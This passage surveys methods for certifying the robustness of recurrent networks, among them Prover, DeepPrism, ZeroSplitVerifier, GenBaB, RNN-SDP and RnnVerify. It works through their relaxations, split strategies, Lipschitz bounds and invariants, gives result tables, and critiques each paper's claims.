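Prover's slower version therefore adjusts the mixture to the property it has to prove. It computes five lower and five upper planes for each product. One of each comes from points in the whole rectangle, and the others come from points in the four triangles that the two diagonals cut off. Each plane must bound the product over the whole rectangle, so the verifier still has only one case to check. Prover then adjusts the mixture weights by gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the correct class's lead, and it can stop as soon as that bound is positive. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so a mixture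 of sound lower planes is also a sound lower plane.

The paper illustrates this with a single LSTM step that has one input in [−1.2, 1.2] and two outputs. The planes with the smallest average gaps give a lower bound of −0.11 on the lead, so the proof fails. Tuning the planes raises the bound to 0.01, and the proof succeeds. The true minimum, calculated directly, is about 0.10, so even the tuned bound loses most of the margin.

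### What Prover proved

On MNIST images split into seven slices, Prover certified larger changes than POPQORN at every slice, with or without tuning. The comparison used only ten images and changed one slice at a time. For changes to the first slice, which take longest to verify, Prover averaged 65 seconds per image without tuning and 348 seconds with it, while POPQORN averaged 2,160 seconds.

In a larger test, every slice could change by up to ε = 0.01. The percentages are out of 100 images that the network classifies correctly, so certified accuracy over all images would be slightly lower.

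| Slices | Memory cells per layer | Layers | Without tuning | With tuning | Time with tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 s |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 s |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 s |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 s |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 s |

Tuning hardly matters with one layer and four slices, but it adds 30 percentage points with three layers. Prover's developers suggest that this is because more layers provide more weights to adjust. At ε = 0.013, the gain is even larger on the two-layer network, where tuning raises the result from 39% to 89%. Tuning helps much less with a longer sequence, and the tuned result falls from 91% to 63% when the number of slices increases from four to seven.

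The speech experiments perturb the sound wave itself, whereas Pal and Johnson's perturb features computed from it. Before the LSTM runs, a fixed procedure converts each short stretch of sound into the energy in ten frequency bands. This involves squaring and taking logarithms, and Prover encloses both operations between straight lines. When the developers used intervals for these two operations instead, the untuned version proved 20% of spoken digits robust at −80 decibels, down from 70%.

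The decibel figure is the size of the largest change relative to the loudest sample in the recording. At −80 decibels, each sample can change by up to a ten-thousandth of the loudest sample's amplitude. In a 16-bit recording at full volume, the smallest step between sample values is about −90 decibels.

The spoken-digit network has two LSTM layers of 32 cells, receives 14.7 time steps on average and is 83.6% accurate. Without tuning, Prover proved 86 of 100 correctly classified recordings robust at −90 decibels. At −70 decibels, tuning doubled the number of proofs. The other speech network distinguishes 35 commands with 80% accuracy. With tuning, Prover certified 75% of its correctly classified recordings at −110 decibels and 46% at −100. Both limits are below one step of a 16-bit recording, even at full volume, so these proofs cover practically no audible change.

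Prover takes longer when a network has more classes because it tunes the planes separately for each wrong answer, or 34 times per speech command. A motion-sensor network with four layers of 256 cells was faster to verify than the speech networks because it has only six classes.

### Choosing planes by volume and surface area

*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the rule for choosing the planes. The upper and lower planes, together with vertical walls along the four sides of the rectangle, enclose a block with a sloping top and bottom, which is the truncated rectangular prism of the title. The paper's verifier, DeepPrism, searches for planes that give this block a small volume and surface area.

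The volume is the area of the rectangle times the distance between the planes at the centre. In place of the surface area, DeepPrism uses a quantity that a linear program can handle: how far each plane rises or falls between its centre and its four corners, added up over both planes. It minimises

α × (distance at the centre) + (1 − α) × (sum of the rises and falls).

Lin and colleagues tried values of α in steps of 0.001 and chose 0.674. The linear program again enforces the constraints only at sampled points, and Prover's correction then makes the planes sound.

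Solving for the two planes together gives the same result as solving for each separately, because the objective and constraints that Lin and colleagues use both split into one part for each plane. This contradicts their argument that earlier methods lose precision by choosing the planes independently. Their volume criterion is also equivalent to Prover's, because both measure the average distance between the planes. Prover's does so by adding the average gap above the surface to the average gap below. DeepPrism calculates this distance exactly instead of estimating it from samples.

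The main difference is DeepPrism's strong preference for flat planes. Let a plane's tilt in each direction be how far it rises from the centre to the edge, and let m be the larger of the two tilts. The sizes of the rises and falls at the four corners then add up to 4m. A tilted lower plane can be at most 2m higher at the centre than a horizontal plane at the surface's lowest value. Tilting is therefore worthwhile only if 2α > 4(1 − α), which means α > 2/3. Below that value, the objective always produces horizontal planes, which are equivalent to interval bounds. DeepPrism uses α = 0.674, which is barely above the threshold.

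For the product gu, α = 0.674 gives the lower plane −0.83g + 0.25u + 0.12, which has the smallest possible average gap. This plane gives the exact minimum of 0.2 for the lead 1 + gu, but for 0.7 + gu − 0.8u it gives a lower bound of −0.4, so the proof fails. A flat plane has small coefficients, so it passes on less of the error from earlier steps, but it also has less slope to cancel against other terms.

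### What DeepPrism adds in practice

With a single pair of planes per product, DeepPrism proves many more MNIST images robust than Prover does. The table gives the share of 100 images proved robust at ε = 0.012. Both verifiers ran on the same computer, and Prover ran without tuning.

| Slices | Memory cells per layer | Layers | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 45% | 83% |
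| 4 | 32 | 2 | 49% | 68% |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 25% | 59% |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 86% | 93% |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 14% | 53% |

DeepPrism took 1.8 to 6.2 seconds per image on these networks, and Prover took 1.5 to 5.5 seconds. RNN-Guard, a 2023 verifier that uses a variant of zonotopes, was slower than both and proved fewer images robust in every row.

DeepPrism's advantage nearly disappears on speech. For spoken digits, DeepPrism certified 88% at −90 decibels and 72% at −80, while Prover certified 86% and 70%. Prover's results on digits match those in its own paper, so the test was probably fair to it. For the 35 commands, DeepPrism certified 46% and Prover 44% at −100 decibels, and both certified 14% at −90. Each test used 100 recordings, so a difference of two percentage points is two recordings. DeepPrism had a larger lead on film reviews, where the changes apply to the numerical vectors that represent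 words. It certified 84% to Prover's 77% at ε = 0.05, and 59% to 48% at ε = 0.07.

DeepPrism also has a multi-plane version, which uses gradient descent to mix several planes, as Prover does. The rule for choosing the planes makes little difference in this version, because gradient descent compensates for a poor choice. The number of planes matters more on some networks. Lin and colleagues divided the rectangle in eight ways and fitted an extra plane to each part. The table shows four of these divisions at ε = 0.014, starting with the four triangles that Prover uses.

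| Network | 4 triangles | 4 rectangles | 9 rectangles | 16 rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 slices, 32 cells, 1 layer | 70% | 70% | 72% | 72% |
| 4 slices, 32 cells, 3 layers | 49% | 71% | 80% | 83% |
| 4 slices, 128 cells, 1 layer | 82% | 83% | 87% | 88% |
| 7 slices, 32 cells, 1 layer | 20% | 27% | 32% | 32% |

Extra planes help most with three layers, but going from triangles to 16 rectangles in that case increased the time per image from 30 to 72 seconds. For speech commands at −100 decibels, the same change raised the certified share from 52% to 67% and the time from 201 to 458 seconds.

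The results for the two-layer network, which Lin and colleagues highlight, call for more caution. At all six values of ε, its running times with 9 rectangles match those of the three-layer network with 4 rectangles to the hundredth of a second. Its times with 16 rectangles match those of the 128-cell network with 4 rectangles just as closely. Someone must have copied these columns by mistake. With 4 rectangles, the two-layer network's certified share also rises from 95% to 97% when ε goes from 0.008 to 0.011, even though a proof at 0.011 covers every smaller ε. Random sampling and random starting weights could explain a difference of that size.

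Longer sequences remain difficult even with 16 rectangles. At ε = 0.017, DeepPrism certifies 38% of the images for the one-layer network with 32 cells when the network reads four slices, and 10% when it reads seven.

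## Splitting only the time steps that matter most

DeepPrism fits its extra planes to parts of a rectangle, but Lin and colleagues then blend them into one plane that must hold over the whole rectangle. A verifier can instead split a neuron's range and treat each part as a separate problem. For example, a ReLU with an input in [−1, 2] is stable on both [−1, 0] and [0, 2], so neither part needs a relaxation. But the verifier must then complete a proof for each part to show that the network is robust.

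### What a split gains and what it costs

In the earlier example, s = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂), where h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. The true maximum of s is 2, but back-substitution gives an upper bound of 3, so it can't prove that s stays below 2.5.

Now split on the sign of h₁. Where h₁ is negative, only the second ReLU is left, and s is at most h₂/2 + 1 ≤ 2. Where h₁ is positive, s is at most

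h₁ + h₂/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3,

which is no better than before. But if we split this branch again on the sign of h₂, s equals 2x₁ in one part and x₁ + x₂ in the other, and neither exceeds 2. The proof needs three branches instead of the four possible combinations, because one branch succeeded early.

This procedure is called branch and bound. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that many earlier verifiers are special cases of it. A verifier can also split the input set, which worked well for VeriS because its networks had one input. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes splitting ReLUs as far more efficient for inputs with many values. Splitting ReLUs also eventually settles every case.

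Splitting every unstable neuron in a recurrent network can take a very long time. With ten unstable neurons at each of seven time steps, there are 70 neurons to split and up to 2⁷⁰ branches, or about 10²¹. At a thousand branches per second, checking them all would take about 37 billion years. Splitting the neurons at only two of the steps gives at most 2²⁰ branches, or about a million, which would take about 17 minutes.

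Most proofs need far fewer branches than the maximum. According to *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, branch and bound can verify networks of up to 100,000 neurons within several minutes if they were trained to be easier to certify. But *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that a poor choice of which neurons to split often makes the search exhaustive.

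### Choosing neurons across the whole sequence

ZeroSplitVerifier, a tool for recurrent networks from June 2026, tries to find the few splits that matter most. It starts with POPQORN's bounds. If these fail to prove robustness, it lists the unstable neurons at every time step and ranks them by their SHAP values. SHAP, a method for explaining networks, divides an output among the quantities that contributed to it. Here the output is the property to be proved, and the quantities are the hidden neurons. The program estimates their contributions from gradients, using random inputs from the perturbation set for comparison.

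In the experiments, the program keeps the five neurons with the largest contributions, whether positive or negative. It therefore selects individual neurons, which may belong to one time step or several, although its developers describe the method as selecting time steps.

The program splits the selected neurons in order of time, because a split changes the ranges at later steps but not at earlier ones. Suppose a neuron's input at the first step lies in [−1, 2], and a neuron at the second step receives the first one's output minus 0.5. The second neuron's input then lies in [−0.5, 1.5], so it is unstable too. But if the first neuron is off, the second receives exactly −0.5 and needs no split, so splitting the second neuron first would be unnecessary in that case.

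Early splits also take more computation. After a split, the program recomputes the bounds at all later steps in both branches. If it traces each step's bounds back to the start of a 32-step sequence, a split at step 2 takes 525 passes through the cell per branch, while one at step 30 takes 63.

The program stops with a proof when every branch succeeds, and without one when it reaches its depth limit or has no selected neurons left to split. The limit in the experiments is 31 splits, which is the number in a full tree with five levels of splits (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) and produces 32 branches. The published pseudocode wastes some of these splits, because when one half of a split succeeds and the other fails, it splits both again, although the half that succeeded needs no more work.

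### Tighter envelopes for tanh and sigmoid

Splitting a tanh or sigmoid at zero leaves two curved halves, but each bends in only one direction, so straight lines can bound them more tightly. On [−2, 2], the tightest upper and lower lines around tanh enclose an area of about 1.59. After the split, the lines for the two halves enclose a total area of about 1.12. The same split on a ReLU would reduce the area to zero, because each half is already straight.

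Zero is the best place to split here because the interval is symmetric. For other intervals, the best point p may lie elsewhere, so ZeroSplitVerifier can choose the p that minimises

(area between the lines on [l, p]) + (area between the lines on [p, u]).

The developers used this rule for LSTMs and split at zero in plain recurrent networks. However, the program splits only neurons whose range contains zero, which is a poor test for smooth functions. Tanh is almost a straight line on [−0.1, 0.1], so splitting there barely helps. The program never splits a neuron with range [0.5, 3], even though tanh bends strongly there and the area between the lines is about 0.53.

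### Soundness and lost precision

A bad ranking can't produce a false proof, because whichever neuron the program splits, the two halves cover its whole range and each has sound bounds. But if SHAP picks neurons that hardly affect the bounds, the program uses its 31 splits on them and reports failure for an input that may be robust. The ranking also depends on randomly chosen comparison inputs, so an unlucky choice can cause the same failure.

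The developers also claim that a split never makes the abstraction looser, because the chosen p gives at most the area of the unsplit interval. This is true of the area but not necessarily of the final bound. Let an input x lie in [−1, 2], let a neuron receive x, and let the lead of the correct class be

0.5 + ReLU(x) − 0.4x.

The lead is never below 0.5. Without a split, the lower line ReLU(x) ≥ x gives a bound of −0.1. After a split, the lead is 0.5 + 0.6x in the positive branch and 0.5 − 0.4x in the negative one. If the verifier restricts x to positive values in the first branch and negative values in the second, both give the exact minimum of 0.5. If it instead evaluates each expression over the full range [−1, 2], it gets −0.1 and −0.3, so the split worsens the overall bound from −0.1 to −0.3 even though the ReLU is exact in both branches.

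The pseudocode of ZeroSplitVerifier narrows the range of the split neuron and recomputes the later steps, but it does not restrict the inputs to match. If the program works as the pseudocode describes, it could fail to verify a robust ReLU network even with unlimited splits. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by adding the condition of each split to the back-substitution with a Lagrange multiplier. In the example, adding a multiple of the condition x ≥ 0 to the positive branch could show that 0.5 + 0.6x is at least 0.5, since 0.6x is never negative there.

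### Results on images and pen strokes

The developers tested plain recurrent networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on the first 50 samples from each dataset. They cut CIFAR-10 images into sequences of 8 to 32 steps and used MNIST stroke data, which represent digits as sequences of 30 to 45 pen movements. They allowed each step to change independently by a Euclidean distance of up to ε.

For each sample, they raised ε from 0.005 in steps of 0.001, up to at most 0.1, until POPQORN's bounds first failed. They then tried splitting at that ε and counted the sample as recovered if the proof succeeded. The general approach follows *Towards an effective and interpretable refinement approach for DNN verification* (2023), in which Li, Bai and colleagues look for the cause of a failed proof as if debugging a program.

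The table gives the share of failed samples that splitting recovered, which we calculated by adding up the results for networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons.

| Data | Steps | ReLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 64% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 42% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 24 | 31% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 31% | 20% |
| MNIST strokes | 30 | 36% | 39% |
| MNIST strokes | 35 | 25% | 24% |
| MNIST strokes | 40 | 25% | 17% |
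| MNIST strokes | 45 | 13% | 21% |

These percentages can make the improvement look larger than it is. If POPQORN proves a sample robust at ε = 0.020 and fails at 0.021, a success at 0.021 counts as a recovery, although it extends the proved range by only 5%. Each sample also has its own ε, so the results do not give the share of samples verified at any fixed ε. The developers also report tighter margins, but the result tables show only the number of recovered samples, not how much the margins improved.

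The recovery rate falls with sequence length because the number of splits stays the same while each extra step adds error. Splitting also recovers fewer samples in large networks. On the stroke data with 128 neurons, it recovered 17 of 200 failed samples for ReLU and 4 of 200 for tanh. In a small network with 16 neurons on CIFAR-10, it recovered 53% of failed samples for tanh and 39% for ReLU, even though a split makes ReLU exact but not tanh. The developers suggest that a few influential neurons determine the margin in small networks, so tightening their bounds is enough.

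Splitting took longer for tanh than for ReLU, because the program has to find new lines to bound the curves in every branch. The SHAP ranking took about the same time for both, since that time depends mainly on the length of the sequence. For both functions, splitting increased the total running time over POPQORN alone.

The developers also tried small LSTMs on MNIST images cut into at most seven slices. With 32 memory cells, splitting recovered 14 of 16 failed samples for one slice, 23 of 34 for two, 18 of 50 for four and 8 of 50 for seven. The share of failures recovered fell from 88% with one slice to 16% with seven. The number recovered peaked at two slices only because so few samples failed with one.

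### Is SHAP a good way to choose?

The developers measured how long the SHAP ranking takes but did not compare it with a random choice or a simpler ranking. Some or all of the recovered proofs might therefore have succeeded with any five unstable neurons.

The SHAP ranking may also be a poor guide to which neurons to split, because it measures how much a neuron contributes to the output rather than how much error its relaxation causes. Suppose neuron A has an input in [−0.01, 2] and reduces the lead by three times its output, while neuron B has an input in [−1, 1] and reduces the lead by its output. A will usually contribute more, so SHAP would probably rank it first. But the upper line for A is at most 0.01 too high, which loosens the bound by about 0.03. For B the error is up to 0.5, so B is the better neuron to split.

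*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses a simpler ranking that would choose B. It ranks the unstable ReLUs at all time steps by the area of the triangle around each, which is |l|·u/2 for a range [l, u]. This gives 0.01 for A and 0.5 for B. The ranking ignores each neuron's effect on the network's output, so it could choose a neuron whose output the network never uses.

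Zhang and Xu use hybrid zonotopes, which are zonotopes with additional variables that can only be −1 or 1, instead of creating a separate problem for each branch. Each ReLU kept exact needs one such variable, and the user sets how many to allow. The rest are approximated with triangles. With 70 unstable ReLUs, an exact description needs only 70 of these variables, but they still have 2⁷⁰ combinations, so the set is hard for a solver to search later. Allowing more exact ReLUs never makes the set larger, and allowing all of them makes it exact. Zhang and Xu illustrate this on a network with ten hidden neurons that simulates a simple control system for five steps.

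### General branch and bound

Shi and colleagues' method, GenBaB, is part of αβ-CROWN and can split any nonlinear operation, including the products in an LSTM. It chooses split points by the same area rule as ZeroSplitVerifier, but computes them in advance and stores them in a table. Building the table takes about 13 minutes for an LSTM and happens once per network.

To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates how much each possible split would improve the final bound. During the first attempt at a proof, it stores linear bounds that express every neuron in terms of the input. It can then estimate the effect of a split without tracing the bounds back through all the layers again. The estimate accounts for both the relaxation error and the neuron's effect on the output.

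Shi and colleagues tested whether the ranking matters, though on feed-forward networks. For one network with sine activations, αβ-CROWN proved 4 of 100 difficult images robust without splitting. Splitting with an older ranking designed for ReLUs raised the number to 9, and the new ranking raised it to 56. Choosing better split points added only another four.

The gains on LSTMs are much smaller. The table gives the number of images proved robust, with a limit of 300 seconds for splitting. The last column counts the images on which an attack failed, which is the most that any sound verifier could prove.

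| LSTM | Prover | αβ-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 slices, 32 cells | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 patches, 32 cells | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 patches, 64 cells | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

The CIFAR-10 results look especially low because Shi and colleagues left out every image that basic CROWN could verify. On the MNIST network, αβ-CROWN verified 19 more images than Prover without splitting, and splitting added two more. Both tools adjust their planes for each product to suit the property, but αβ-CROWN starts from the McCormick planes, which is one reason for the 19-image gain.

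ZeroSplitVerifier starts from POPQORN's bounds, which are looser than Prover's. Choosing better planes might therefore verify many of the same samples without any splits, and the two approaches can also be combined.

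## Long sequences: Lipschitz bounds and invariants

POPQORN, Prover and GenBaB verify an unrolled network, so each proof covers only one sequence length. Suppose a neuron sums its inputs, and the correct class leads by 0.205 minus the error accumulated in the sum. If each input can change by 0.01, the error is at most 0.20 after 20 steps, and the network is robust. After 21 steps the error can reach 0.21, which is enough to change the answer.

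A sensor that runs continuously produces a sequence with no fixed length. A proof that covers every length needs either a limit on how much each step amplifies an error or a condition on the hidden state that every step preserves.

### What unrolling costs

According to *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020), in 2019 Akintunde and colleagues proposed the first method for verifying recurrent networks. Their tool, RNSVerify, unrolls the network and passes the result to a verifier for feed-forward networks. For t steps and n neurons with memory, unrolling adds (t − 1)·n neurons.

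Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, measured how this affects the running time on a network that steers a simulated lunar lander. The network has two recurrent layers of 32 neurons, and the property limits the lander's angle at a given step to π/30. The table gives running times in seconds, with a limit of 10,000 seconds.

| Step | RNSVerify | Direct encoding | Direct encoding with bounds |
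|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | out of time | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 10 | out of time | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Hosseini and Lomuscio's direct encoding, published in 2023, writes each step into a mixed-integer linear program without building the unrolled network. The 2025 version first computes bounds on every neuron, so the solver doesn't have to consider both states of a stable ReLU. This makes it much faster, but its running time still grows about eightfold between steps 5 and 10. At that rate, step 30 would take more than two weeks.

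### When errors fade

Let e(t) be the distance between the hidden states of two runs after t steps, one on the original sequence and one on the changed sequence. If each step multiplies an existing error by at most ρ, and the new input adds at most ε, then

e(t) ≤ ρe(t − 1) + ε.

When both runs start from the same state, this adds up to

e(t) ≤ ε(1 + ρ + … + ρᵗ⁻¹) = ε(1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ) for ρ ≠ 1.

With ρ = 0.9, the error never exceeds 10ε, however long the sequence is. With ρ = 1, the bound after 50 steps is 50ε, and with ρ = 1.1 it is about 1,164ε.

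For a plain recurrent network with ReLU or tanh, the largest stretching factor of the matrix W is a valid ρ, because neither activation increases distances. *Diagnosing and Preventing Instabilities in Recurrent Video Processing* (2020) applies this bound to video networks whose recurrent part has several convolutional layers. It multiplies the layers' stretching factors and trains the network so that the product stays below 1.

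This restriction limits the network's memory. With ρ = 0.9, a difference between two states shrinks to about half a percent of its size after 50 steps. *Stable Recurrent Models* (2018) proves that a feed-forward network reading only a limited number of recent inputs can closely approximate such a model. Keeping half of a difference for 1,000 steps would require a ρ of at least 0.9993, which would raise the limit on the error from 10ε to about 1,440ε.

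A stretching factor above 1 does not mean that errors really grow. Take a state with two values,

u′ = max(0, 0.5u + v) and v′ = max(0, 0.5v + x).

The stretching factor of this W is 1.21, so the recursion gives a bound that grows without limit. But if x changes by at most ε, the error in v never exceeds 2ε, because an error of at most 2ε becomes at most 0.5 × 2ε + ε = 2ε at the next step. The error in u then never exceeds 4ε. Measuring u in units four times as large reduces the stretching factor to 0.64, so the recursion also gives a finite bound.

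*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) tracks a separate error for each state value in this way. For a linear network with state matrix A and input matrix B, the errors follow

wₜ = |A|wₜ₋₁ + δ|B|1,

where δ is the largest input change and 1 is a vector of ones. The paper claims that the resulting output range is exact for every linear network with fixed weights, but this is false. If two state values both copy the input and the output is their difference, the output is always 0, while the formula allows ±2δ. The method is still sound, but incomplete.

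### A Lipschitz constant by convex optimisation

Hamelbeck and Schiffer's method, RNN-SDP, looks for better units automatically. It adapts LipSDP, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes for feed-forward networks. RNN-SDP unrolls the network but uses only the differences between two runs.

Suppose a neuron's input differs by a between the runs and its output by b. The slope of tanh or ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so b lies between 0 and a, and therefore

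b(a − b) ≥ 0.

Let Δx contain the input changes at all steps, Δh₀ the change in the initial state and Δy the change in the last output. The program looks for the smallest L and a positive weight λᵢ for every neuron at every step such that

‖Δy‖² − L²(‖Δx‖² + ‖Δh₀‖²) + 2Σλᵢbᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≤ 0

for all possible values of the differences. In any two real runs the sum over neurons is at least zero, so the rest of the expression is at most zero. This means that L is a valid Lipschitz constant.

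For one neuron with output y = 3·tanh(2x), let x change by d. The condition is

9b² − L²d² + 2λb(2d − b) ≤ 0.

With λ = 9, the left side equals (36 − L²)d² − (3b − 6d)². This is never positive if L = 6, which is the exact Lipschitz constant.

For a whole network, the left side is a quadratic expression in all the differences. Requiring it never to be positive is a condition on a symmetric matrix, and minimising L² under such a condition is a semidefinite program. Semidefinite programs are convex, so any local minimum a solver finds is also a global minimum.

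The matrix has mN + n(N + 1) rows for m inputs, n hidden neurons and N steps. With 3 inputs and 32 neurons, that is 382 rows for 10 steps and 3,532 for 100. A 30-frame colour clip of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs per frame, so even with 32 neurons the matrix would have over 93,000 rows and 8.7 billion entries. Each program bounds only the last output, so the user has to solve 100 programs to bound the outputs at all 100 steps. Hamelbeck and Schiffer give no solver times.

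Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested RNN-SDP on 100 networks that predict the water levels in three connected tanks. To get a lower limit on the true Lipschitz constant, they used gradient ascent to search for pairs of sequences whose outputs differ as much as possible. The certified constant was less than 1% above this limit for one step and about 30% above it for long sequences. They think that most of this gap comes from their relaxation, but the search, which used five starting points, could also have missed the worst pair. Random sampling would have been misleading, because even ten million pairs gave clearly lower values than the search. Restricting the inputs to [−1, 1] lowered the certified constant by only 1.1% on average.

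The average constant was largest for short sequences and levelled off after about ten steps, because a change in the initial state has less and less effect. For these networks, the bound over the whole sequence therefore depends mostly on the early steps, where the method is tightest.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer do not compare RNN-SDP with the product of layer norms, which takes almost no computation. RNN-SDP can't do worse, because using the same weight for all neurons at each step matches the product bound. With different weights, it can do much better. In the example with u and v, the product of 50 stretching factors is about 12,000, while giving u and v separate weights has the same effect as changing the units. The tank networks do not show how large this advantage is in practice. Their training kept the stretching factor of W below 1, so the product bound was also finite for them.

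Even when the Lipschitz constant levels off, the certificate can weaken as the sequence grows. For the linear neuron h′ = 0.9h + x, the constant approaches 2.29. If each of 100 inputs changes by ε, the combined change has Euclidean length 10ε, so the certificate allows an error of about 23ε. At 10,000 steps it allows about 229ε, although the true error never exceeds 10ε. The simple recursion therefore works better for this neuron when the perturbations lie in an ℓ∞ ball.

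Developers can also build the bound into the network. *R2DN* (2025) describes recurrent networks that are contracting for any values of their trainable parameters, so the effect of their initial state decays exponentially. Hamelbeck and Schiffer object that an earlier design of this kind, the recurrent equilibrium network, ignores errors in the initial state. *BoBDeLaN* (2026), which uses such networks for robot control, adds a term for unequal initial states to the guarantee, and this term does not depend on the sequence length.

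### A condition that every step preserves

Jacoby and colleagues avoid unrolling by using an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that each step preserves. In their example, a neuron computes

v = max(0, m + x),

where m is its previous value, starting at 0, and x lies in [−3, 3]. They want to prove that v stays below 16 for five steps. The invariant is m ≤ 3(t − 1). It holds at t = 1, because m is 0. If it holds at step t, then v is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is the same condition for step t + 1. At step 5, m is therefore at most 12 and v at most 15.

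Their tool, RnnVerify, checks this on a single copy of the network, with m and t as extra inputs, so the network it verifies does not grow with the length of the sequence. A standard verifier first proves that one step preserves the invariant, and then that the invariant implies the property.

The tool finds the slope of the invariant by trial and error. With a slope of 2, one step can raise v to 2t + 1, so the condition fails. A slope of 4 gives a valid invariant but allows v to reach 19 at step 5. Any slope of at least 3 and less than 3.25 proves the property.

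When errors or values fade, a straight line is a poor choice of invariant. Consider

v = max(0, 0.5m + x), with x in [−1, 1].

The condition 0 ≤ m ≤ 2 holds at every step, since 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. But RnnVerify only tries upper bounds of the form α(t − 1), and the smallest valid α is 1, so the upper bound on m at step 180 is 179. Jacoby and colleagues report the same problem in their experiments, where the tool proved fewer cases as the sequences got longer.

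If a layer has several memory units, their bounds depend on one another, so RnnVerify uses a mixed-integer program to find all the slopes at once. This program includes every time step, but only for one layer, and it was never the slowest part of the computation.

### What RnnVerify proved

On a small network with one hidden layer, RnnVerify solved a case with 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not finished after 24 hours. The main test used six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons each and sequences of 2 to 20 steps. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the 2,850 cases (67%), with a median time of 5.4 seconds, and could not decide the other 931.

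In the cases that Jacoby and colleagues describe as robust, the proof compares the correct speaker only with the runner-up. The networks distinguish 20 speakers, so the proof does not rule out a change that makes one of the other 18 score highest.

The networks were also easier to verify than real speech recognisers, because they have only 2, 4 or 8 memory units per recurrent layer, use ReLUs and have no gates. The original input is the same at every step, although the changes of up to 0.01 may differ between steps. In a real recording, the features vary over time, so one condition covering the inputs at all steps would have to be much wider. The paper's appendix describes a way to relax this requirement. Jacoby and colleagues leave LSTMs to future work.

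### Searching for the invariant from both ends

Hosseini and colleagues compute the invariant from the network instead of choosing its form in advance. They verify controllers whose actions affect the next input. They also prove that no algorithm can answer every verification question over unlimited time, so their method must sometimes return "unknown".

It searches in two directions. The forward search starts from the initial states and applies the network repeatedly until a step adds no new states. For the neuron v = max(0, 0.5m + x), the search produces the ranges [0, 1], [0, 1.5], [0, 1.75] and so on. These approach [0, 2] but never reach it, so the search does not finish.

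The other search starts from all possible states and shrinks the set by applying the network repeatedly. If m can be anything in [0, 10], the next ranges are [0, 6], [0, 4], [0, 3] and [0, 2.5]. After four steps, v cannot exceed 2.5, so the verifier only has to check the first few steps separately.

An ordinary verifier can use the same idea. If the hidden state always lies in a known range, such as [−1, 1] for tanh, the verifier can unroll only the last k steps and let them start from any state in that range. A successful proof covers every sequence that ends in the same k inputs. This works only if the influence of earlier inputs fades quickly enough.

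Hosseini and colleagues proved that a controller with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart forever. The proof for each of the four limits on the pole's angle took less than 12 seconds and applies to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart's physics. For another controller, with 32 neurons, the method found an invariant for the tightest limit, π/40, in 41 seconds, but timed out on two wider limits. The π/40 invariant also covers those two, because a pole that stays within the tightest limit stays within the wider ones.

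In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) argue that existing tools over-approximate hidden states too coarsely. Their method samples hidden states that occur when the trained controller runs, and estimates the probability of failure with a statistical bound on the estimate's error. This avoids many inconclusive results but does not prove that failure is impossible.

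### An invariant that comes with the architecture

In some networks, the update rule itself supplies the invariant. Mamba is a sequence model that updates its state with weights computed from the current input. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, study a version in which each state value follows

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + (1 − aₜ)cₜ, with aₜ between 0 and 1.

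Both aₜ and cₜ depend on the input. Each new state is a weighted average of the old state and cₜ, so if those two lie in [−M, M], the new state does too.

Bounding the difference between two runs is harder, because aₜ can be arbitrarily close to 1. The recursion with a single ρ then gives no finite limit. Humphries and Midgley solve this by measuring the change in the model's timescale, the quantity that determines aₜ, as a ratio. If the timescale changes by at most a factor eʳ, then aₜ changes by at most (eʳ − 1)(1 − aₜ). A step that forgets very little therefore also adds very little error. If cₜ changes by at most η, the error satisfies

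e(t) ≤ aₜe(t − 1) + (1 − aₜ)E, where E = η + 2M(eʳ − 1).

Since this is again a weighted average, an error that starts below E stays below E at every length. For M = 1, η = 0 and r = 0.01, the limit is about 0.020. Humphries and Midgley construct two runs whose difference comes arbitrarily close to 0.010, so any bound based on the same three numbers can be at most about twice as tight.

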